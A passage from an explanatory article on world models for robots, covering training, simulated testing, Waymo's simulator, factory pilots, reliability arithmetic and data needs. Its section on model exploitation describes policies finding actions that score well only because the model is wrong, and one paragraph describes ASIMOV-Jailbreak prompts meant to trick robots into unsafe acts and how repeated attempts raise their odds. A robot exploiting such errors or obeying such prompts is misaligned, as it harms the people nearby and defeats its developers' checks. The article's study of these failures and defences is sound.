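2. The researchers added a policy that imitated the players and a reward model that predicted whether a task, such as making a pickaxe, had succeeded.
3. The policy practised in the world model, starting from recorded situations, without touching the real game.

In the third phase, another part of the network estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Training then compares each imagined step with that estimate and minimizes

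Loss = ½ × (mean of ln π(a | s) where the result was worse) − ½ × (mean of ln π(a | s) where it was better) + 0.3 × KL(π, π₀)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. The first two terms make disappointing actions less likely and successful ones more likely. KL measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, a frozen copy that still imitates the players.

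Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it found diamonds in 0.7 percent, or about seven games. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had obtained diamonds. A vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of its games. Practice inside the world model helped more with harder items and let the agent reach them sooner.

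A rate of 0.7 percent is far below what a good player achieves. The researchers also helped the agent with the long-range plan by giving it a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond.

Dreamer 4's world model needed surprisingly few action labels. The researchers trained versions on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. They then measured how much of the benefit of full labelling each version kept:

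| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% |

In another test, the training data included actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model kept 76 to 80 percent of the benefit in the game's two other dimensions, which look very different. It could therefore apply what it had learned about the controls to places that appeared only in unlabelled video.

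This test measured the quality of predicted video, not whether an agent with 100 hours of labels would find diamonds. The agent that found them learned from the actions in the whole dataset. Minecraft's controls also work much the same way everywhere, while closing a robot's gripper affects a wet cup differently from a dry one.

### Practising for a real robot

By 2026, several teams had moved from games to real robots. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started with a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations and ran it on a robot to collect data for a world model. The vision-language-action model then practised inside the world model. It made several attempts from each starting point, a reward model scored them, and training made the actions in the better attempts more likely. This raised the success rate by an average of 16.7 percentage points across six real tasks.

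The biggest gain the researchers highlight was in packaging a phone, a four-stage task, where success rose from 30 to 75 percent. They started many short rollouts from recorded moments at the beginning of each stage and rewarded the policy for completing that stage alone. If practice had always begun at the first stage, the predictions would have drifted before the policy reached the last one, and a weak policy would rarely have got that far.

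*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), which used a world model's feedback in reinforcement learning, probably reported the highest average gain on real robots in 2026. Average success on four tasks rose from 43.4 to 75.1 percent, 13.7 points above π0.5. On the cup task, success rose from 33.3 to 83.3 percent. The phone result is better evidence about long tasks, where learned models usually do worse.

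The quality of the world model also affects how much the policy learns. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared Ctrl-World, an existing robot world model, with a new model trained to follow actions more closely. The same starting policy was given the same amount of practice in each. On four real tasks, the policies trained in the new model had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so a 12-point lead is only three successes, but the new model's policies did better on all four tasks.

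*World-Gymnast* (2026) could start practice from a single image, including one from the robot's own camera just before a task, so practice doesn't always need a large set of recorded situations. In principle, a robot could photograph an unfamiliar kitchen and practise in a model of it before touching anything.

### When the model is wrong in the robot's favour

Practice and planning are both vulnerable to *model exploitation*, in which a policy or planner finds actions that succeed in the model only because the model is wrong. As a result, a robot can choose very poor actions even when its model is right about nearly all of them.

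Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 different pushes. A hundred of them are good and really move the cup to the middle 80 percent of the time. The other 900 work 10 percent of the time. The model gives the correct probability for 991 of the pushes. For nine of the bad ones, its video shows the fingers passing through the handle and the cup arriving safely, so it predicts 95 percent success. The planner considers n pushes at random and makes the one with the best prediction. It will find at least one of the nine mistakes with probability

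1 − 0.991^n

and whenever it finds one, it chooses it. On average, this gives:

| Pushes considered | Predicted success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 17% |
| 10 | 59% | 52% |
| 30 | 81% | 61% |
| 100 | 89% | 38% |
| 800 | 95% | 10% |

A little search helps a lot, but with too much, the predicted results keep improving while the robot's actual performance gets worse. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, because every update makes actions with high predicted rewards more common. The vanishing fireballs in Ha and Schmidhuber's model of *Doom* were an example of this model exploitation.

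Robot world models can predict success for actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in recordings of successful tasks, for example by weakening the grip or letting go too early. They ran the altered actions to see which failed, then had world models predict the results. After further training on its usual data, a model called Cosmos Policy still rated about 80 percent of 484 failing sequences as likely successes, and it was no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

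The training data probably explain much of this, because they contain few failures by skilled operators. When Xu and colleagues added the altered actions and their real results to the training data, the share of failures rated as successes fell to between 30 and 43 percent in four training runs. On a real arm, a similar measure fell from 90 to 33 percent.

The altered recordings also worked much better than an equal number of new failures by the robot's own policy. The average gap between the scores of successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered recordings and 0.014 with the new failures. This fits the earlier argument for paired experiments, because each altered recording shows a different action from the same starting point.

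The repaired model was more accurate, but it wrongly predicted failure for 38 percent of successful sequences, up from 31 percent. The repair didn't improve the robot's average success rate across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, which was 96.6 percent with the altered recordings and 96.8 percent without them. Those tasks left little room for improvement, so a harder set would better test whether the repair is useful.

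Another defence is to keep the policy close to recorded behaviour. Dreamer 4 does this with a KL term, which penalises the policy for choosing actions that no recorded player tried, however good the predicted outcome looks. The drawback is that a robot may miss a good solution that nobody demonstrated. Hafner and colleagues also avoided training the world model only on successful clips, because that would have made its predictions too optimistic.

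Another defence is to distrust uncertain predictions. A developer can train five models and lower an action's score when they disagree. If one model scores a bad push at 95 percent and the other four score it at 10 percent, the average is 27 percent, and the planner will prefer a push that all five score at 80 percent. However, this doesn't help if all five learned from the same successful demonstrations and make the same mistake.

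Fresh data can correct mistakes that the models share. As a policy changes, it reaches situations that the original recordings don't cover, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often there. The method behind WoVR+ therefore pauses practice, runs the improved policy on the real robot for a limited number of attempts, and retrains the world model on the results. Its short rollouts also give errors less time to grow.

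A developer can also search for failures. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards futures in which the task goes wrong. Demonstrations that fail in these futures count a tenth as much in training the policy as those that still succeed. The resulting policies favoured movements with more room for error and succeeded more often than ordinary policies in tests of 20 attempts per task.

The World Action Planner has some protection because it searches so little. In simulation, it generated about six rollouts per decision and did better than a random-sampling planner that tried 16, even though that planner used the simulator itself instead of a learned model.

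### Testing a policy without the robot

Testing a policy thoroughly can take thousands of attempts on real robots, and developers want to repeat the tests whenever they change the policy. A world model can simulate these attempts instead. The policy chooses actions based on a starting image, the model generates the next images, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends.

Google DeepMind's robotics team tested robot policies inside the company's video generator, Veo 2, after training it further on robot recordings. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 attempts by real two-armed robots. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, and people judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The simulator ranked the eight versions well, and its success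 rates correlated with the real ones.

The simulator also predicted what would make a task harder. The researchers edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to handle, then recreated those scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. That figure is based on only a few conditions, so its exact value is uncertain, but the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would cause the most trouble. The videos also showed why, as when the robot was told to pick up a pink brush and reached for a more familiar banana.

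However, the predicted success rates were too low, which can happen even when the correlation is high. If four policies really succeed 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time and a simulator predicts 10, 20, 30 and 40, the correlation is a perfect 1. A developer could use such predictions to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether it was reliable enough to sell.

The Veo simulator was too pessimistic, whereas other world models predict success for failing actions. The two tests measured different things. Xu and colleagues used actions that closely resembled successful ones, while the Veo simulator had to keep a whole attempt coherent, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Such an error can make a successful attempt look like a failure as easily as it can make a failing one look like a success, so the direction of the bias probably depends on the model and the task.

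A simulator is especially useful for tests that would be dangerous in reality. In one generated scene, a robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" when a person's hand was near the block, and its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers repeated the scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

*OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, June 2026) reported a similar correlation from a much smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained on about 181,000 clips of robots and people. Wu and Gao used it to assess seven policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of policies on real robots, in 65 sessions each. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.852, and between the two rankings it was 0.75. With only seven policies, the true correlation of success rates could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.98.

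OSCAR's test was also easier than the one with Veo, because it replayed actions that each policy had already chosen based on images from a real robot's cameras. The results show that OSCAR can predict roughly what a given series of movements will do, but not that a policy would choose the same movements based on OSCAR's images, which is necessary for replacing the robot. *WorldGym* lets policies respond to generated images, and it also reports a high correlation with real success rates.

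The judge adds its own errors. Wu and Gao used GPT-5, which agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 real clips. It recognized 66 percent of the successes and wrongly passed 10 percent of the failures. If a policy's true success rate is p, such a judge will on average report

0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56p

A policy that succeeds 80 percent of the time would appear to succeed 55 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 40 percent of the time would appear to succeed 32 percent. The better policy still ranks first, but the difference shrinks from 40 points to about 22. At a true success rate of about 23 percent, false successes and false failures cancel out, so average success rates can agree closely even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

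Model exploitation is less of a danger in testing, because the policy hasn't practised in the simulator. But if developers test hundreds of versions and always keep the one with the highest simulated score, they can end up selecting versions that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. They still need occasional real-world tests.

### Waymo's simulated roads

Self-driving cars are closest to using such a model routinely. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February, when its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. The company has long tested its driving software in simulation. The new model, based on Genie 3, generates the data that a car's cameras and lidar would record. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.

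Engineers can control the model by changing the car's own movements, by rearranging the road, traffic lights and other road users, or by describing a scene in words. Changing the car's movements can show, for example, whether it could safely have gone ahead when it actually gave way. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record. A version that needs less computation handles longer scenes, such as negotiating a narrow lane.

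The main attraction is the ability to simulate rare events. Waymo shows its car meeting a tornado, an elephant and a vehicle driving the wrong way. A model trained only on Waymo's own drives would have had few or no examples of these to learn from, but Genie 3 had already learned from a huge variety of other video.

The simulation is also hardest to check for these events. Waymo's announcement includes no figures on how well simulated outcomes match real ones, and nobody has a set of real elephant encounters for comparison. A generated elephant can still reveal that the software fails to recognize one, but it is weaker evidence about what a real elephant would do when the car brakes.

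Driving suits current world models better than housework does. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, so the simulation rarely has to model the friction between two surfaces exactly. A robot that handles cups depends on contact all the time, and Choromanski and colleagues report that their simulator is still weak at contact, especially with small objects.

### Learned models and physics simulators

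Conventional simulators calculate movement from equations that programmers wrote. To simulate a cup, someone has to supply its shape, mass and friction, then make the rendered image look like what the robot's camera records. Choromanski and colleagues say this visual matching can take experts months. A learned model can start from one photograph and generate cloth, liquids and people, which are hard to simulate with equations.

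Waymo describes a similar advantage over simulators that reconstruct a recorded street in 3D. The reconstructions look convincing along the original route but break down when the car takes a very different one, because the cameras never recorded what it would pass. The learned model generates the missing scenery. That scenery may not match the real street, which is acceptable for testing whether the car drives sensibly but not for finding out what was behind a particular parked van.

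A physics simulator is better when exact movement matters more than how the scene looks, because it applies known laws even to unfamiliar objects. Its errors are easier to trace. For example, an engineer who finds that cups slide too far can correct the friction. *From World Models to World Action Models* describes how developers match such a simulator to a real scene. They reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, replay recorded robot movements, and adjust the physical settings until the simulated results agree with the recording. This works well for a rigid cup on a known table, but doing it for every drawer in every home would take far too much effort.

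Several of the new systems already combine the two approaches. The World Action Planner, OSCAR and WoVR+ use ordinary geometry to calculate where the robot's arm or hand will be after each command, then draw it as a simple figure for each frame. The video model has to predict only how everything else will respond. The robot's joints follow known equations, so there is little reason to make a network learn them from video. In OSCAR's tests, drawing the movement gave much more accurate video than feeding the commands to the network as numbers.

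## How far are robots with world models from general use?

Suppose a family asks a new robot to clear the table after dinner, in a kitchen it has never seen and without rehearsal. To be worth having, the robot must succeed nearly every time, finish in minutes rather than hours, and cost no more than the family would pay for the help. As of late 2026, no robot can do all of this. The best ones meet some of these requirements in some settings, usually ones chosen by their developers.

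### Sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. It had tested the model on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) describes the job, known as *kitting*, in which Apollo 2 humanoids took loose metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time in the test, which DeepMind calls a pilot.

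The factory was a harder test than a laboratory, but the robot did only one job with one kind of part. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apollo's maker, Apptronik, said the models improved a lot over a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. Weeks of extra training for each chore would be impractical for a family.

How good a 96 percent success rate is depends on what counts as one success. If each bracket counts separately, a robot that handles 1,000 brackets in a shift gets 40 wrong. If a success is a whole tray of ten brackets placed correctly, the robot gets only about 4 in 1,000 wrong.

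The result is weak evidence for world models. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada (2026), calls the system a vision-language-action model (VLA), a kind of policy that need not predict anything about the scene. Prediction may have helped in training, however. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulated trials from a scene filmed with real cameras, using what DeepMind calls a digital twin. That term usually means an explicit 3D copy of a place that a physics engine can run, so the method may be closer to conventional simulation than to Genie 4.

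DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box. Depending on the task, its success rate was 30 to 100 percent higher than the previous version's, and it worked 20 to 30 percent faster. But even a doubled success rate can be low. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists DeepMind's results for the model it had released in July:

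| Task on an Apollo humanoid | Success |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tie a bin bag | 44% |
| Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

The two light bulb results show how uneven these skills are. The robot failed nearly two times in three when screwing a bulb in, probably because it had to align the thread itself. When it removes a bulb, the thread is already aligned.

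### Fifty tasks and three minutes of practice

Nvidia's GR00T 2, also from November, does involve a world model, because it is a world-action model (WAM) built on Cosmos. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) describes a test with 50 tasks the robot had never practised. With no demonstrations on that robot, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. One demonstration per task raised this to 71 percent, and five raised it to 95 percent. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, and the extra training took about half an hour on a gaming graphics card.

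That is far less data than V-JEPA 2 or DreamZero needed for a new robot, but Nvidia chose only from tasks on which the model had already passed 80 percent after five demonstrations. The average after five was therefore bound to be high, and it can't show how often five would be enough for other tasks. The 40 percent also comes from tasks that are fairly easy for the model to learn.

The rise from 40 to 95 percent suggests that such a robot might still suit a workshop where someone can spend three minutes showing it each job. It would be of little use to a family that expects it to work straight away, because it fails at most new tasks. Nvidia reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn already uses GR00T 2 in automating server production.

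*Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) describes a model that learned four laboratory procedures from footage recorded by cameras on a person's head and wrists. Dexter, a robot with two fingered hands, then performed all four, although nobody had guided it through them by remote control.

### What a ranking leaves out

Developers' own tests are hard to compare, because each company picks its own tasks and conditions. *RoboArena* (2025), a project of several universities and Nvidia, tries to solve this by letting evaluators at many sites choose their own. An evaluator runs two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, and records which did better. A program combines these verdicts into a rating for each policy, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. In the chess system, known as Elo, the probability that policy A beats policy B is

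1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of about 190 points means that A wins three times out of four.

But such a lead doesn't measure how often either policy finishes the job. Suppose an evaluator counts only the trials where exactly one policy succeeds. If A succeeds 90 percent of the time and B 75 percent, A wins about three in four of those trials. A also wins about three in four if it succeeds 6 percent of the time and B 2 percent. The policies in the first case might be nearly ready to sell, while those in the second would fail at almost everything.

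Both main kinds of policy had reached the top of the ranking by mid-2026. A version of Cosmos 3 ranked first when Nvidia wrote its June report. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes an open VLA from the Chinese start-up Spirit as a contender for first place. But Spirit's rating was based on few trials, and the volunteers who run them often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. RoboArena has since started marking such ratings as uncertain.

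Absolute success rates are available from RoboLab, a simulated benchmark whose ranking, according to Nvidia, correlates strongly with RoboArena's. The lower half of its table includes several policies that are familiar from research papers. These are their rates in three sets of trials:

| Rank | Policy | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Cosmos3-Edge-Policy | 26.7% | 16.8% | 15.0% |
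| 18 | π0-FAST | 23.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| 19 | GR00T N1.6 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| 20 | π0 | 6.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Sixteen policies rank above these, so the table doesn't show how well the best robots perform. A simulator can also rank policies correctly but get their success rates wrong, as the Veo simulator did. Even so, π0, which was among the leading robot policies when it came out in 2024, completed only one trial in 220 in the third set, and that is far from general use.

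The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence examined 102 public benchmarks for robots, world models, self-driving cars and drones, and found them fragmented and too far removed from practice. Some of the benchmarks' creators also compete on them. 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, also reports that the academy launched its own set of tests for physical AI on 24 November.

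### Twenty steps in a row

Clearing a table might take 20 steps, such as picking up a cup, carrying it to the dishwasher and setting it in the rack. If a robot gets each step right 96 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it finishes the whole job with probability

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44

A robot that gets each step right 96 percent of the time would still fail at a 20-step job, such as making dinner, more than half the time. To finish 99 percent of such jobs, it would need to get each step right 99.95 percent of the time, cutting its failure rate by a factor of 80, from one step in 25 to one in 2,000.

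This calculation assumes that one failure ruins the job. A person who fumbles a cup just picks it up again, and a robot can do the same if it notices the mistake and the cup is still in one piece. Let p be the chance of getting a step right and r the share of failures that the robot both notices and can undo. With one retry, a step succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × r × p

and with unlimited retries the probability is p / (1 − (1 − p)r). For a p of 0.96, the chance of finishing all 20 steps is:

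| Failures the robot notices and can undo | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 44% |
| Half | 66% | 66% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 92% |
| All | 97% | 100% |

Allowing more than one retry makes little difference. A robot that succeeds on 96 percent of steps gains more from a higher r, which means recognizing more of its mistakes.

GR00T 2 provides some evidence for this. Nvidia paired it with a reasoning model that divides a long job into stages, monitors progress and selects the next step. The combined system assembled a toy plane, a tractor and a toy car from scattered parts in 98, 97 and 97 of 100 attempts. Without the reasoning model, GR00T 2 succeeded in 71 to 84 of 100. Not all of the improvement comes from catching mistakes, because the reasoning model also does the planning.

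Noticing a mistake can be difficult, however. Nvidia's researchers acknowledge that GR00T 2 sometimes overlooks a half-turned screw. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that supervises robots, has to find the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports an accuracy of 91.3 percent and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 millilitres, enough to make a nearly full cup overflow.

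The assumption that failures are independent is also strong, and dropping it can make the result better or worse. Suppose the 4 percent of attempts that fail all involve a few slippery cups that the robot can never hold. Checking and retrying won't help with those cups. But if all the failures come from 4 percent of kitchens, perhaps because of bad lighting, the robot completes the whole job in the other 96 percent. A buyer would care a great deal which case applied, but an average success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

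Retries also help people who want to misuse a robot. DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of 1,500 prompts designed to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that the robot's safety rate was 98.8 percent with Argon supervising, while Infobae gives 99.5 percent. If each new trick has a 1.2 percent chance of working, someone who tries 50 of them has about a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This risk is greater in homes and shops, where people will try to trick robots for fun, than in locked factories, where few such people can reach them.

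### Reliability, speed and cost

Reliability also determines much of the cost. A robot might complete one step every 10 seconds and need a person for one minute after each failure. If it succeeds at 96 percent of steps, it fails about every four minutes, and one person can look after about five such robots. At 99.9 percent, it fails about every three hours, and one person could in principle look after more than 160. At 96 percent, the robots may save little money compared with having people do the work.

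Robots with world models also compete with ordinary machinery at fixed workstations, where the pace is steady and the task is a single movement. 日照新闻网's *中国世界模型公司都在做什么* (2026), a Chinese overview of the industry, reports that specialized equipment is still cheaper and more reliable there. It predicts that world models will be worth their cost where tasks vary, surroundings change and the robot must recover from failures. Robots with world models are also least reliable in those conditions.

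The purchase price is harder to assess. DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to partners and has not announced a price. Nvidia plans to release GR00T 2's weights in December 2026, which would make the software cheap to try, but the buyer would still have to pay for the robot.

Speed depends partly on how long the model takes to compute its next prediction. A robot can send its camera images to a data centre, as Gemini Robotics 2.5 does, but then it has to wait for the network as well. The alternative is a computer on board, which has limited power and cooling. Published figures for Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer made for robots, differ by a factor of about 50:

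| Model | Type | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2 Turbo | WAM, reduced in size | 0.124 seconds |
| Kairos 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | World model that outputs actions | 0.125 seconds |
| π0.5 (3.3 billion) | VLA | 0.139 seconds |
| Cosmos3-Nano (16 billion) | World model that can generate video | 6.486 seconds |

The first figure comes from Nvidia, as reported by Infobae. The other three come from the Chinese overview, which promotes Kairos and its developer, so the comparison may understate Cosmos's performance. The Cosmos model is also twice the size of Kairos, and the two models' predictions may cover different lengths of movement. If each prediction supplied 1.6 seconds of movement, as DreamZero's does, a robot that waited 6.5 seconds for each one would stand still 80 percent of the time. If each prediction took an eighth of a second, the robot could compute the next movement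 while carrying out the previous one.

WAMs evidently no longer have to be slow if their developers make them smaller. With GR00T 2 Turbo, a humanoid served popcorn in all 48 trials and cleared a table in 93 percent of attempts. It succeeded less than half the time at wiping up a liquid with a towel under its foot.

Even an eighth of a second is long when something slips. A falling cup drops

½ × 9.8 × 0.124² ≈ 0.075 metres

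or 7.5 centimetres, before the next prediction is ready. A fast network like the one in ZimaBlue, which updates every 33 milliseconds, would react after about 5 millimetres, although that figure was for a desktop graphics card. Robots will probably need something like a reflex for grip, with the world model working more slowly above it.

The reasoning model that made GR00T 2 so dependable is slower still. When the robot sorted rubbish, it waited more than seven seconds on average between the reasoning model's decisions. Twenty decisions add well over two minutes to a job. Until the models get faster, checking more often would catch more mistakes but make the robot slower.

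### Where more data would have to come from

Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on 402,730 hours of video from people wearing head cameras, 10,184 hours from people using hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours from remotely controlled robots. Only about 5 percent of the total came from robots, even though Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world.

Zhu Jun, who founded the Chinese AI company Shengshu, compares the available data to a pyramid. Internet video forms the wide base, from which a model can learn that cups don't float upwards. Recordings from real robots form the narrow top, and show whether a particular grip will slip or force will break something. Zhu thinks a model needs the video to develop broad skills and the robot recordings to be of practical use.

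Estimates of how much data robots need are rough. According to the Chinese overview, China has hundreds of thousands of hours of usable recordings of real interactions, and many believe commercial use will take tens of millions. The overview does not show how the second figure was derived. Working 2,000 hours a year each, 1,000 robots would need ten years to record 20 million hours. Beijing's city government has a smaller goal of over a million hours from at least 100 real settings.

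*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* predicts that no deployment of robot hardware will match the quantity of internet video in the foreseeable future. This seems right, but robots may not need that much data. If operators cost $20 an hour, 20 million hours would cost $400 million, a small fraction of what AMD agreed to pay for World Labs. Machines, buildings and breakages would cost extra. Collecting varied data could be harder than collecting many hours of it, since a thousand robots in a thousand similar warehouses would mostly record the same few situations.

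Video of people can replace part of this. Nvidia tested Dexter on 72 tasks with different amounts of human video in its training data. Going from none of the video to all 402,730 hours of people working raised success from 50 to 70 percent on the real robot, and from 64 to 77 percent in a video simulation. Even with all of the video, the real robot still failed 30 percent of the time.

### Touch and unfamiliar bodies

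Video from a head-mounted camera shows where a person's fingers go but not how hard they squeeze. GR00T 2 also takes no direct touch data as input, which probably contributes to mistakes like the half-turned screw, because a tight screw and a nearly tight one look the same but feel different.

Recordings of touch are much scarcer. According to Infobae, DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on a dataset with 5,000 hours of touch during manipulation, about an eightieth of the hours of human video used to train GR00T 2. The developer of Kairos built a glove that can detect a force of 0.01 newtons, about 1/300 of the weight of a 300-gram cup, so it is easily sensitive enough to register the start of a slip. The glove's dataset contains 17 million frames, or about 157 hours if it recorded 30 frames a second, from 50 people in only two real homes.

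Combining such datasets is difficult because companies have not agreed on what to record. Ren Guanghui, who directs algorithms at the robot maker AgiBot, says the industry still has no standard for which senses a world model needs or how to align them. One glove may measure pressure at each fingertip, while another measures how each joint bends. Video has less of this problem because nearly every camera produces the same kind of picture.

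Touch may be less important than this suggests. Physical Intelligence's robots learned to insert keys by sight alone, and many household jobs are less delicate. But GR00T 2 reached 95 percent after five demonstrations on tasks that Nvidia had selected for success, and a job that needs touch might not have been selected.

Differences between robots' bodies cause a related problem. In July, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that moving skills from one robot to another "remains incredibly difficult". Her team nevertheless reduced the time this takes, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the July model could adapt to a new robot in a few hours. GR00T 2 uses mostly the same network for every robot and adds small modules that turn its general plan into commands for a particular robot's motors.

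A few hours per body is acceptable for a manufacturer, which adapts the model once and sells the robot many times. Dexterity is a bigger obstacle. Recordings of people are most useful to robots with hands, but those robots did worst on several of the jobs in DeepMind's July results. Franka arms with simple two-fingered grippers scored 74.2 percent on general picking and placing, but a gripper can't copy everything a person does with ten fingers.

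### Robots that manage without a learned world model

The Mercedes-Benz test is the best evidence that robots can do useful work without predicting video. VLAs also have more years of engineering behind them, and Spirit's position on RoboArena suggests that they remain competitive on varied tasks. However, VLAs are known to handle change poorly. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, cites a study in which several struggled after someone moved the objects or reworded the instructions.

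Lorica, a data scientist who writes about AI, changed his mind because of a different approach by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley. Goldberg has language-model agents write the robot's program instead of controlling the robot directly. In his group's system, Graph-as-Policy, a program is a network of separate modules for jobs such as recognizing an object, grasping it and planning a path. The agents run the program in a simulator, find the module that fails and rewrite only that one. On one benchmark, the resulting program performed nearly as well as one written by human experts.

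The agents can also build the simulator. Goldberg gave a language model a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar, and access to a physics engine. The model built a simulation of the scene, and agents used it to improve the program before it ran on the real robot. In one trial the robot knocked the bar over, because nobody could reliably tell from the video how heavy it was. A learned world model would have had the same difficulty.

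Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has tried a version of this in its customers' warehouses. Agents studied 500 events from its parcel-sorting robots and developed three possible improvements in about ten hours. The company tested all three on working robots for ten days. Two made the robots slower, and the third raised their output by 4.2 packages an hour, so Ambi installed it on 30 percent of its American fleet. This is a good way to do engineering even if most of the ideas fail, because each one takes little effort to try.

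Lorica concludes that developers of learned world models must show what these models add beyond a language model, existing robot software and a physics engine. This is a fair demand for jobs that stay within known limits, such as sorting parcels. It is harder to meet the family's request with those tools, because the physics engine would need an accurate description of everything on the table, including the wet cloth and the leftover noodles. In Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, language models that directed a robot through code did well at reasoning but badly at handling dishes.

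GR00T 2 already combines the two approaches. Its reasoning model can mark on the camera image where the robot should grip an object and where to put it. With these marks, the success rate on short object-moving tasks rose from 40 to 92 percent on one type of robot and from 30 to 70 percent on Dexter. The earlier failures evidently occurred largely because the robots couldn't identify where to reach, since the WAM could often complete the task once it had a target.

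### When might general robots arrive?

People who build robots disagree less about the obstacles than about how soon they will be overcome. In December 2026, Zhang Lihua, a professor at Fudan University, predicted that the use of world models in household robots, self-driving cars and other fields would speed up over the next three to five years. Zhang also founded a company that sells a physics engine for training robots. The prediction would be easy to meet, since an increase from a hundred household robots to a thousand would count.

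Yu Kaicheng, director of a new centre for world models at Westlake University, compares these models to early language models and expects further scaling to bring a sudden jump in ability. ZimaBlue's gains from more video offer some support for this. But the robot recordings at the top of Zhu's pyramid still have to be made, whereas the text that language models learned from already existed.

The two leaders of DeepMind's robot work were more guarded when they presented their 96 percent result in November. Kanishka Rao, a director there, said the remaining 4 percent would be difficult. General use requires both the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things, but Parada said developers have to choose between the two.

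The rate of improvement is the optimists' best argument. DeepMind's two models came out less than four months apart, and on some tasks the second succeeded twice as often. Cutting the failure rate from one in 25 steps to one in 2,000 would mean halving it a little more than six times. That would take about two years if developers halved it every four months, or until early 2033 if they halved it once a year. These rates are only illustrations. The last failures tend to be the hardest to remove, and a robot that failed only once in 2,000 steps at sorting brackets would still have to become as reliable in the family's kitchen.
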